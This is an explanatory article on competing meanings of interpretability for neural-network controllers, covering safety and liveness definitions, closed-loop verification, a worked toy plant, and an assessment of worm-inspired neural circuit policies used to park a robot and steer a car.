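# What "interpretable" means for neural networks in safety-critical control

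## Neural controllers, safety, liveness and the meanings of interpretability

A neural controller is a neural network that takes the state of a physical system, or sensor data about it, as input and outputs a control action, such as a steering angle or a spacecraft's thrust. Engineers call the physical system the plant. In classical control, an engineer writes the rule that turns states into actions. A neural controller is usually trained instead, often by deep reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulation, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The trained controller computes each action through a long series of arithmetic operations, using weights that no engineer chose.

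Some of these controllers already run on real hardware. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, on a nanosatellite named InnoCube. An attitude controller keeps a satellite from tumbling and points its camera, sensor or antenna at a target (University of Würzburg). The team trained the network entirely in simulation. One reason for using a neural network was that classical controllers take a long time to design and perform poorly when the model of the satellite is inaccurate.

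A single bad action by a neural network controlling a car or an airliner can kill people, and those who have to approve such a controller often say that it should be "interpretable". Some mean that a person can understand how the controller decides. Others mean that someone can prove that the controlled system never enters a bad state and eventually reaches a good one. A controller can meet either demand without meeting the other.

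### The closed loop

Count time in steps, k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write x(k) for the state at step k, which may be one number or a list of them (position, velocity, fuel), and π for the controller, so that the action at step k is π(x(k)). The plant is a function f that takes the current state and the action and gives the next state. Controller and plant together form the closed loop:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)))

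This equation turns a starting state x(0) into a run x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. Each action changes the next state the controller receives, so a small error early in a run can carry the system to states that training never covered.

An open-loop property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, not the plant. It states that whenever the input satisfies some condition P, the output satisfies some condition Q. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes how verification programs check such properties. The program searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but gives an output that violates Q, and proves the property if it can show that none exists. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the running time manageable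 in every case as the network grows.

Even a successful proof of this sort establishes only a property of a function, not the safety of a car. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, state that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify safety, because it ignores the physical feedback. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, had made the same point about input-output checks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) adds that in earlier work a human designer picked the input-output properties to check, and that without a model of the dynamics the designer has no principled way to decide which outputs are safe.

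The cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues shows a remedy for that last complaint. One car follows another, and the controller sets the relative acceleration at intervals of at most T seconds. The safety requirement is that the distance between the cars stays above zero. The first step is to prove, without reference to any network, that a whole range of allowed accelerations, called a "control envelope", keeps the cars apart forever. From that proof, the method derives a formula that specifies which accelerations are admissible at each distance and relative speed. A verification program then checks that the network's output satisfies the formula in every relevant state. This check is purely open-loop, but it guarantees safety in the closed loop because the formula already accounts for the physics of the two cars.

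Without such a formula, one has to follow the loop through time. The naive way is to unroll it, with one copy of the network for each step, but Mandal and colleagues note that this greatly complicates verification. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, instead describes computing an outer estimate of all the states the loop could enter. The estimate for one step becomes the input for the next, so any overestimation compounds. A cruise control must be safe on a trip of any length, but according to Teuber and colleagues, guarantees from time-bounded analyses typically cover seconds, not minutes or hours.

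### Safety and liveness

The vocabulary for these requirements comes from computer programming in the 1970s. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted proofs for programs that run several processes at once. Such a program can execute its steps in so many different orders that nobody can test them all. He observed that a correctness proof has to establish two different kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his running example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. One safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually terminates. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that he took both words from Petri nets, an older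 formalism where they have similar but formally very different meanings.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat every run as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Here σ denotes an infinite run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states, and β any infinite continuation.

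- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ lies in P.

When a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite run, because what it requires may happen later. A recording of a finite run can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property.

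The continuations in these definitions can be any sequence of states, including ones that no real plant could produce. Safety and liveness in this sense are classes of requirements. Calling a controller "safe" or "live" is shorthand for saying that its closed loop meets a particular safety or liveness requirement.

Many requirements belong to neither class. For example, "the spacecraft eventually docks, and stays below the speed limit until it does" combines a safety property (no speeding before docking) with a liveness property (docking happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

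To prove this, let P be any property, and let S be the smallest safety property that contains it. Let L be the set of all runs except those that lie in S but not in P. A run that belongs to both S and L must belong to P, and every run in P belongs to both, so P is the intersection of S and L. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose it is not. Then some finite sequence α has no continuation in L, so every continuation of α lies in S but outside P. Removing those continuations from S leaves a smaller set that still contains P. This set is also a safety property, since a run that begins with α now violates it at a recognisable point. That contradicts the choice of S as the smallest safety property containing P, so L is a liveness property.

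The theorem allows safety and liveness to be proved separately, by different methods. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof uses an invariance argument, which shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity shrinks with each step and cannot shrink for ever.

"Reaches the goal" is a liveness property, but "reaches the goal within k steps" is a safety property, because once k steps have passed without success, no continuation can satisfy it. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, described the same shift for real-time systems: a response that comes eventually is a classical liveness property, while a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. A method that follows the closed loop for a fixed number of steps can therefore prove that a controller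 meets a deadline, which also proves that it eventually reaches the goal. If the controller misses the deadline, the method has not shown that it would never reach the goal.

Control papers use "safety" and "liveness" more narrowly than the 1985 definitions do. For Mandal and colleagues, a safety property holds if every state in every run satisfies some condition, and a liveness property holds if every infinite run contains at least one state that satisfies some condition. They call the combination a reach-while-avoid task, in which every run from a permitted start must reach a goal state and never enter an unsafe one. Sun and Shoukry (2021) likewise give reach-avoid as their example of safety and liveness properties in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*. In this literature, "live" mostly means that the system eventually reaches the goal,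 even if it doesn't stay there or return. This usage leaves out properties such as "passes through the goal infinitely often", which the older definition also counts as liveness.

### A plant small enough to check by hand

Take a plant whose state is one number and whose action simply adds to it:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

Every run starts at x = 1. States with |x| above 1.5 are bad, and the goal is to reach |x| ≤ 0.1. Three controllers, each a one-line formula, behave quite differently.

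| Controller | Run from x = 1 | Avoids bad states | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, … | yes | yes, at step 4 |
| u = 0 | 1, 1, 1, … | yes | never |
| u = 4 − 3x | 1, 2, 0, … | no, at step 1 | yes, at step 2 |

With u = −0.5x, the state halves at every step. Halving never increases |x|, so if |x| starts below 1.5 it stays below 1.5. This is the invariance argument for safety. Outside the goal, |x| is greater than 0.1, so each step reduces it by more than 0.05. Since |x| cannot be negative, this can happen only finitely many times before the state reaches the goal. This is the well-foundedness argument for liveness. Control engineers call a function used as |x| is here a certificate. The same controller fails the requirement "within 3 steps" because the state at step 3 is 0.125, which is still outside the goal.

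With the controller u = 0, the system stays safe but never reaches its goal. The equation refutes liveness, because under this controller the next state always equals the present one. A recording of the run 1, 1, 1 cannot refute liveness, however long it goes on.

The last controller reaches the goal faster than u = −0.5x, but it passes through the bad state 2 on the way. It also does not stay at the goal, since the state goes from 0 to 4, then to −4, then to 12. The controller still satisfies the liveness requirement in the narrow sense used in the control papers, because the run contained a good state.

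The toy example also shows why the proof must include the plant. The controller u = −0.5x satisfies the open-loop property that |u| never exceeds 0.75 while |x| is at most 1.5. A controller that always outputs 0.75 also satisfies it, but moves the state from 1 to 1.75 in a single step. For this plant, the useful open-loop property is that |x + π(x)| is at most 1.5 whenever |x| is at most 1.5, and writing it down requires the plant's equation. If the plant responds five times as strongly, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + 5u(k), the same controller u = −0.5x produces the run 1, −1.5, 2.25, which is unsafe.

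### Interpretable to a person

The toy controllers are all easy to understand, but one of them is dangerous. So it matters what people meant when they asked for interpretability, and in most of machine learning they meant human understanding.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a machine-learning system interpretable if it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human", but they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Dao and Lee's (2020) survey, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, adapts this definition so that someone without deep knowledge of neural networks should be able to see why a network decides as it does. It repeats the earlier paper's reasons for wanting interpretability.

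Those reasons are the more original part of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper. They argue that a system needs explaining only when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people care about. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally, which they cannot do for a consideration that was never written down. Safety is one of their examples of incompleteness, because for a complex task nobody can list every scenario in which the system might fail, or flag every undesirable output in advance. Another is a mismatched objective, where the system optimises a stand-in for what its owners want.

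The toy plant has a gap of this kind. The controller u = −x moves the state from 1 to 0 in a single step and meets both requirements. If the state were the position of a train carriage, that jump would throw the passengers to the floor. A proof of the two stated properties would not reveal this problem, but an engineer who reads the formula might well notice it.

In the same paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim give aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that does not need explanation. They exempt a system if bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it. Only the second condition could apply to aircraft, and it depends on a track record that a newly trained network replacing such a system would not have.

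They also proposed ways to test whether an explanation works. The most demanding is to give the explanation to real users doing the real task and see whether they perform better. In a simpler test, people see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say what change to the input would alter it. The least demanding test uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the size of a decision tree, which makes sense only if someone has already shown that people find such models easier to understand.

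In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that the meanings he could infer differed. He divided these meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws further information from a trained model, often without showing how it works.

Lipton placed three ideas under transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is about the training method, for instance a proof that training will converge to a unique solution. This idea is close to the verification-centred view because it counts a theorem as a form of interpretability, but the theorem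 is about how the model was produced, not what it will do to a plant.

Simulatability depends on a model's size. Lipton argued, against common opinion, that a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This matters for control because researchers often offer trees and rule lists as the readable alternative to a network.

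Post-hoc explanations include captions in words, heat maps over an image, simple models fitted around a single decision, and similar examples from the training data. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way, and that they may decide by one process and explain by quite a different one. In his example from reinforcement learning, one network chose actions in a game, and researchers trained a separate model to produce verbal explanations like those human players had given. These explanations could sound plausible but lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network it explains computes.

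Lipton asked whether trust is just confidence that a model will perform well. If it is, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy, and interpretability isn't needed for trust. He thought the demand for interpretability made more sense where the training objective differs from the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim made a similar point a year later about incomplete problem statements. Lipton recommended that anyone claiming a model is interpretable first give a specific definition of the term.

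Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected much more strongly to post-hoc explanation. She argued that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may rely on different variables. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

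Her alternative is a model that is interpretable by construction. She grants that no all-purpose definition can exist, because the notion varies with the domain, but says that such a model usually has a form constrained to make it useful to someone or to obey known structure in the domain, such as a physical law or an output that only rises with a certain input. Often the constraint is sparsity, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Such a model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to what the model computes.

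The point about approximate explanations applies even more strongly to control, because an error at one step of a closed loop affects later states. Suppose a trained network for the toy plant outputs −0.5x everywhere in the safe range except between 0.45 and 0.55, where it outputs 1.2. The formula u = −0.5x agrees with the network on about 97% of that range, and most people would call it a good explanation. But under the network, the run from 1 goes to 0.5 and then to 1.7, which is a bad state. The percentage of states where the formula and the network agree is a poor guide to how runs behave, because the states that come up in a run depend on the plant.

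The rest of Rudin's case is less secure here. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and her evidence is good for the problems she worked on. A three-rule model that uses age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, and in her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But these are predictions from tables with meaningful columns. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep networks perform much better, though she expects designers can build in some interpretability without losing performance. Lipton says he mainly considered supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. The definitions most later papers cite come largely from settings where a model makes one prediction and a person then acts on it.

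### Interpretable through proof, or through data

Under the verification-centred definition, a neural controller is interpretable if someone can verify the safety and liveness properties of its closed loop, even if no one understands how the network arrives at its actions.

The argument for this definition is tied to the spacecraft controller that prompted it, and aviation regulators treat explanation and assurance as separate duties. The two families of definitions give different answers, at least on the toy plant. All three controllers are simulatable, since a person can work out expressions such as 4 − 3x in their head, but only u = −0.5x has both required properties. Conversely, a program could prove that a network with a million weights satisfies |x + π(x)| ≤ 1.5 throughout the safe range, even though no person could follow the network's arithmetic. Rudin's models that obey physical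 constraints fall between the two families, because a constraint on a model's form is also a provable property of the model.

Nearly a decade after Lipton's complaint, "interpretability" still has no agreed definition. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, written for control engineers, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) call it a subjective term that is hard to define precisely. For their paper, they define it as a mapping from inputs to outputs that people can understand, "particularly through closeness of predictions to training data". They connect this with explanation by example, one of the post-hoc methods on Lipton's list. If the system can show the nearest training example and how far it is from the input, a person can see why the system's confidence is high or low.

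The technical form of the idea is distance-awareness, which means that a network's error bound should grow steadily as the input moves away from the nearest training point. To derive the simplest such bound, let L be a limit on how fast both the true function and the network can change per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant), and let ε be the largest possible measurement error in the training data. If the network fits the data, it differs from the true function by at most ε at the nearest training point. At a distance d from that point, each can have changed by at most L·d, possibly in opposite directions, so the error is at most 2L·d + ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.25 at a distance of 0.1 and 2.05 at a distance of 1. Ataei and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by passing the error through the network layer by layer, with a final block of splines (piecewise polynomials) whose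 errors have known formulas. They measure distance-awareness on sampled inputs but do not prove that it holds everywhere.

The paper explicitly distinguishes this problem from verification. A verifier can inspect every weight of a finished network and checks that a constraint holds for all inputs. The paper's bound compares the network with an unknown function that can be observed only through data. In the control experiment, a conventional planner steers an agent among other moving agents, and a safety filter corrects its actions. The network only predicts how the other agents will move, with a bound on the prediction error. The filter's guarantee holds only if that bound and the assumed Lipschitz constant are valid. In the experiment, the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1%.

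## Small neural circuits that park a robot and steer a car

Rudin proposed building models that need no separate explanation, rather than explaining black boxes. At about the same time, researchers at TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT were trying something similar for robot controllers. They based their designs on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 8,000 synapses, or connections between neurons. These are enough for the worm to control 96 muscles, sense touch and chemicals, and adapt its behaviour. The researchers hoped that a controller with similar neurons and wiring could also do a lot with few parts, and that people could then work out what each part does.

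In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues took the circuit that makes the worm recoil from a tap and learned new parameters for it so that it could do other jobs, such as parking a real rover. The group later designed its own wiring diagrams, first for another parking robot and then for a car.

### A neuron whose speed depends on its input

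An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. The neurons in these controllers have a voltage V that changes continuously, like the voltage across the membrane of a living cell. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Worm-inspired Neural Networks for Interpretable Robotic Control*, give an equation that, for one neuron with inputs from other neurons j, amounts to:

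C · dV/dt = w₀(E₀ − V) + Σⱼ ŵⱼ(Vⱼ − V) + Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ(Eⱼ − V)

gⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−σⱼ(Vⱼ − μⱼ)))

- C is the neuron's capacitance. A larger C makes the voltage change more slowly.
- w₀(E₀ − V) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to its resting value E₀.
- ŵⱼ(Vⱼ − V) comes from an electrical synapse, a direct link that pulls the neuron's voltage toward the voltage of neuron j.
- wⱼgⱼ(Eⱼ − V) comes from a chemical synapse, which pulls the voltage toward a fixed value Eⱼ. That value determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits the neuron, and wⱼ is its maximum strength.
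- gⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 for how far open the chemical synapse is. It is half open when the sending neuron's voltage equals μⱼ, and σⱼ sets how sharply it opens.

Collecting everything that multiplies V gives the neuron's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds. If the inputs stay steady, the voltage covers about 63% of the distance to its new value in a time τ:

τ = C / (w₀ + Σⱼ ŵⱼ + Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ)

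Because gⱼ depends on the input, so does τ, which is why the group called the model a liquid time-constant network. Suppose C = 1, w₀ = 1 and the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, with one chemical synapse of strength 4 that pulls the voltage toward 0. While the synapse is closed, the neuron rests at −70 millivolts and its time constant is 1. When the synapse is fully open, the neuron moves toward −70/5 = −14 millivolts with a time constant of 0.2, so the input that activates the neuron also makes it react five times faster.

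In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, Hasani (2020) proved two results about these networks. First, the voltages and time constants stay within fixed bounds, which makes sense because every term in the equation pulls the voltage toward either a fixed value or another neuron's voltage. Second, with enough neurons, such a network can approximate any continuous dynamical system over a finite time, as closely as one likes. Those systems include dangerous controllers, so the neuron model by itself rules out very little.

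### The parking robot

To turn these neurons into a controller, Lechner and colleagues defined six "design operators", each a way of connecting two neurons, X and Y, to produce a particular relation between their activities.

| Operator | Relation between X and Y |
|---|---|
| Excitation | X activates Y through an excitatory chemical synapse |
| Inhibition | X suppresses Y through an inhibitory chemical synapse |
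| Coupling | An electrical synapse makes X and Y rise and fall together |
| Sequencing | X and Y become active one after the other |
| Conservation | X and Y stay active together, which can store a memory |
| Selection | X and Y compete to be active |

An operator's behavior depends on its learned weights as well as its wiring. For example, the simplest form of conservation is a neuron that excites itself. If the synapse is strong, the neuron has two stable voltages, around −70 millivolts (off) and −20 millivolts (on), and can store which of the two it was in. If the synapse is weak, only the resting voltage is stable and the memory disappears. A reader who sees "conservation" on a wiring diagram therefore has to check the learned weight before concluding that the circuit has memory.

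Five rules specify how to assemble the operators into a controller:

1. Give each basic movement in the task its own command neuron. Connect two command neurons by sequencing if their movements follow each other, by conservation if they run in parallel, and by selection if they exclude each other. If a movement has to last, add a conservation link from its command neuron to itself.
2. For each condition that should trigger a movement, add an "upper interneuron" that excites the right command neurons.
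3. Identify the signals that make the condition true, and couple them to that interneuron.
4. Add one sensory neuron for each measured quantity, and couple it to interneurons in such a way that particular pathways lead from particular inputs to particular actions.
5. Add one motor neuron for each control action. Command neurons excite the motor neurons they should drive and inhibit those that would work against them.

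The team applied the rules to a wheeled robot, the Pioneer P3-AT, using three circuits. The first drives the robot forward until a filtered laser-scanner signal indicates a free parking spot. The main circuit then uses the robot's position and heading to take it through six movements. This circuit has six command neurons and three motor neurons for turning right, turning left and reversing. A third circuit inhibits the motor neurons if sonar detects an obstacle behind the robot.

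The main circuit has 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters. A search algorithm set the parameters by repeatedly making random changes to a population of candidate settings and favouring the best. Its cost function added up the squared differences between the robot's actual position and heading and those on a reference path. The smallest conventional recurrent network in the comparison had 943 parameters, about 19 times as many. But the conventional networks had to reproduce the small circuit's outputs, which served as the ground truth, so the comparison doesn't establish that a conventional network needs 943 parameters to park a robot.

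Lechner and colleagues ran two noise tests. In the first, they added random noise to all the sensory neurons and followed it through the layers. The noise faded on its way to the motor neurons, and the robot still parked decently when the noise was as strong as the output signal. In the second, they fed noisy inputs to the small circuit and to the conventional networks, and the small circuit's outputs changed considerably less. They suggest that the neurons' capacitance filters out the noise. That would also fit the slight shift they observed in the timing of the outputs, because a filter that smooths fast fluctuations also delays the response to real changes.

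The paper's claim to interpretability is that "the function of every node is known" from the design rules. In Lipton's terms, this makes the circuit decomposable. The claim is fairly strong for the parking circuit, because a person chose each neuron's function before training. But the search algorithm optimised only for matching a path, and its cost function did not penalise neurons for departing from their intended functions. The diagram is therefore a more reliable guide to the designers' intentions than to the trained circuit.

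The team makes a weaker claim for a larger task, controlling a robotic arm with seven joints and a gripper in simulation. They linked each joint sensor to two interneurons chosen at random, and claim only that the layered design makes this controller more transparent. The paper doesn't prove safety or liveness for either robot. The cost function for parking has no term for obstacles, and the evidence that the robot reaches its spot consists of recorded runs.

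### From parking to steering

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller, called a neural circuit policy, that keeps a real car in its lane using a front camera. Five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns by sliding small filters over an image, reduce each picture to 32 numbers. These feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which drive a single motor neuron. The 19 control neurons have 253 synapses. The output is the curvature of the path the car should take, and a short formula converts it into a steering-wheel angle.

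The layers have the same names as those in the parking robot, but the wiring method had changed a great deal. According to Hasani's thesis, the new procedure has four steps:

1. Create the four layers (sensory, interneuron, command and motor).
2. Connect each neuron to a set number of randomly chosen neurons in the next layer, and decide by the equivalent of a coin toss whether each synapse excites or inhibits.
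3. If a neuron has no incoming synapse, give it as many as its neighbours have on average, again at random.
4. Add random connections among the command neurons, so that the network can retain information from earlier images.

No engineer decided which of the car's neurons would handle left turns. The parking robot's neurons had their roles before training, but the car's neurons acquired whatever roles they have during training, and the researchers had to find them afterwards. The car's controller is therefore further from Lipton's transparency and closer to post-hoc explanation, even though its network is still small enough to draw.

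The networks learned by imitating recorded human driving, with extra weight on curves. Hasani compared the neural circuit policy with an LSTM (a widely used recurrent network with gates that control its memory), a CT-RNN (a recurrent network whose neurons have fixed time constants) and a purely convolutional network, which treats each image separately. The first test used about five hours of recordings from the Boston area. Each network predicted the human driver's path on recordings held back from training.

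| Controller | Control neurons | Parameters after the convolutional layers | Parameters in all | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 19 | 1,065 | 80,485 | 3.22 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,273 | 85,693 | 3.43 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,897 | 104,317 | 3.17 |
| Convolutional network | n/a | n/a | 5,068,900 | 4.28 |

The standard deviations of these errors are all around 4 or higher, so the test doesn't show which controller is better. The wiring did seem to affect learning. When Hasani connected the same 19 neurons all to one another, or wired them at random without the usual plan, the average training error rose from 0.43 to more than 2.

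The second test used a modified Toyota Prius on a private track. Networks trained on public roads did not drive well there because the track is narrower and has no lane markings. The team therefore trained new ones on 94 minutes of driving on the track. A person brought the car to 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h) and handed the steering to the network. Whenever the car left the road, the person steered it back and recorded a crash. Each network drove five laps with clean images and two laps at each of three levels of random pixel noise.

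The neural circuit policy coped best as the noise increased. The LSTM, which had the lowest error of the four on recordings, drove off the road under heavy noise. Hasani attributes such failures to training in which the network's output never affects the next image, as it does in driving. This closed-loop problem is a good reason to test on a real road. Still, the test covered a handful of slow laps on one track, with one kind of disturbance, and every network received the same sequence of random noise. It is evidence that this controller tolerates noisy pixels, but it didn't include glare, snow or pedestrians.

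### Attention maps and the roles of single neurons

The case for interpretability relies on two kinds of picture. The first is an attention map, a heat map over the camera image. Hasani made these maps with VisualBackProp. It averages the outputs of the deepest convolutional layer into one coarse map, enlarges that map, and multiplies it by the averaged outputs of the layer before. It then repeats the enlarging and multiplying back to the first layer. The final map is brightest where every layer responded strongly.

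The neural circuit policy's map was bright around the road's horizon. The LSTM's map was usually bright along the roadsides and varied with the lighting. The CT-RNN's map was inconsistent, and the convolutional network's map highlighted the roadsides but not the road. Hasani concluded that only the neural circuit policy had learned the right causal structure for the task.

The maps don't support that conclusion. They can show which parts of the image produced strong features, but not which parts changed the steering. The calculation uses only the convolutional layers, not the 19 control neurons or the steering command, so two controllers with identical convolutional layers would get identical maps even if one steered left and the other right.

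Descriptions of the result also differ. The thesis describes looking at the roadside as a fault of the rival networks. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says the group's own networks focus on "the curbside and the horizon" and calls this highly desirable. MIT's *These neural networks know what they're doing*, an article about a follow-up study, quotes him as saying "we didn't quantify it" about the attention finding.

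In the thesis, Hasani measured how much the maps changed when he added noise to the images. He used the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. The neural circuit policy's maps changed least. A stable map is useful in a controller, but a network could consistently rely on the wrong parts of the image.

For the second kind of picture, Hasani recorded each neuron's activity and time constant during a drive and plotted them on a map of the track. One interneuron was active in left turns and also reacted faster there, while another responded to right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns, and another made small corrections on the straights. Hasani wrote that every cell in the network can be read this way, and he told AIhub that the role of every cell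 can be identified "at any driving decision".

These plots are more informative than any plot one could easily draw for a network with millions of parameters, but they show only correlations. A neuron that is active in left turns may cause the turn, or may merely reflect a turn that other neurons are causing. Silencing the neuron and seeing how the steering changes can help show which. Hasani did this kind of experiment, called ablation, on LSTM cells in another chapter of the thesis, but the driving chapter's account of neuron roles is based on the plots.

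Another of Hasani's results suggests that the neurons' roles are less distinct than they look. He used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of neurons that accounts for the most variation in their activity. The best combination accounted for 92% of the variation in the neural circuit policy, 83% in the convolutional network, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. Hasani reasonably takes this as a sign that the neural circuit policy represents driving concisely. But it also means that its neurons' activity varies mostly along a single line, so many of the roles may be versions of one signal, roughly how sharply the road is bending, with different signs and thresholds.

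### Hasani's definition of interpretability

Hasani's thesis is unusual among engineering works on this subject in that it states what he means by the word. Section 1.1.1 begins on the explanation-centred side. Interpretation is the process of giving explanations to people, and one model is more interpretable than another if people can better comprehend its internal dynamics, its decision-making and its outputs. He notes that no formal definition exists, and for more rigour he turns to a list of qualities that people want from machine learning:

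- **Causality** concerns how changes in the network's parts change its decisions.
- **Fairness** means that decisions don't depend on certain sensitive features, among which he includes gender, ethnicity and image backgrounds.
- **Robustness and reliability** mean that the network keeps working when its inputs or parameters change somewhat.
- **Usability** means that users get information that helps them with their task.
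- **Trust** is the user's confidence in putting the system to work.

Hasani ends the section by defining interpretability as "the method that investigates whether" a system has these qualities. He says he uses "interpretability" and "auditability" interchangeably, which may be why the 2020 paper has "auditable" in its title.

The opening and closing definitions of interpretability differ. Suppose a computer proves that small changes to the input of a huge network never change its output by more than a certain amount. The proof counts towards interpretability under the closing definition, because it establishes robustness, but it doesn't make the network any more interpretable under the opening one.

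If interpretability is a method for checking whether a controller is reliable, it's also unclear how to classify a controller that clearly fails the check. It could count as interpretable, because the check worked, or as uninterpretable, because it isn't reliable.

Hasani combines the two families of definition most directly when he discusses trust. He writes that "any form of stability and convergence guarantees" raises trust, which is the verification-centred idea, and that trust can also come from a better understanding of the system's dynamics, which is the explanation-centred idea. The second claim is circular, because it makes interpretability partly a source of trust when interpretability is also supposed to be a way of checking for it.

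A mixed definition isn't necessarily bad, since an engineer approving a car would like both understanding and guarantees, but success on one can be mistaken for success on the other. Under the closing definition, crash counts and noise tests are evidence of interpretability, although they don't show how the controller decides. Hasani himself sometimes distinguishes interpretability from robustness. In the press release *New deep learning models* from ISTA (a newer abbreviation for IST Austria), he names them as separate advantages of the model.

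The stability results in the thesis also do not show that the car stays on the road. They bound the neurons' voltages, and therefore the steering command, but this is only an open-loop property, like the limit on |u| in the toy example.

### Whether small and sparse means interpretable

A person can't work out by hand what the network will do next, even though it has only 19 neurons. It processes 30 images a second and updates itself six times for each image. With 253 synapses, that comes to about 45,000 synapse calculations for every second of driving, each involving an exponential, and the result depends on what the network computed before. The controller is therefore not simulatable in Lipton's sense, but a person can still inspect it neuron by neuron, which is a real advantage.

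The 19 neurons are also a small part of the system, since the convolutional layers have 79,420 of the 80,485 parameters, almost 99%. All the recurrent controllers in the comparison had the same convolutional layers, so the whole neural circuit policy is only about 23% smaller than the whole LSTM system. The much larger size ratios in the thesis and the publicity come from leaving out the convolutional layers, or from comparing with the five-million-parameter convolutional network.

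The inputs to the "left turn" interneuron trace back to some of the 32 numbers from the convolutional layers, and these numbers have no names or agreed meanings. The interneuron responds to whatever combination of them went with left turns in the training data, so it will also respond if a shadow or a line of fresh tar produces the same combination. Its misfires can't be predicted from its label. Predicting them would require understanding the convolutional layers, and the thesis provides only the attention maps to explain those layers.

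The driving study does not make up for this gap with a proof that the car stays in its lane. Such a proof would require equations for the car's motion and a model of how the camera image changes as the car moves. Members of the group worked on guarantees separately. ISTA's publication list for Mathias Lechner includes a 2021 paper on verifying neural networks defined by differential equations and a 2022 paper on learning controllers with reach-avoid guarantees.

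The 2020 controller differed from its rivals in both its neurons and its wiring, so the original comparison could not show which made it interpretable. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) called the separate contributions "still poorly understood". They trained networks with each combination of neuron and wiring to keep a simulated car in its lane, and ran 125 drives per season in summer and winter conditions. Liquid neurons drove without a crash, even with moderate noise, whether the wiring was sparse or all-to-all. Sparse wiring improved driving performance most for the simpler fixed-time-constant neurons, which matched this result only when sparsely wired.

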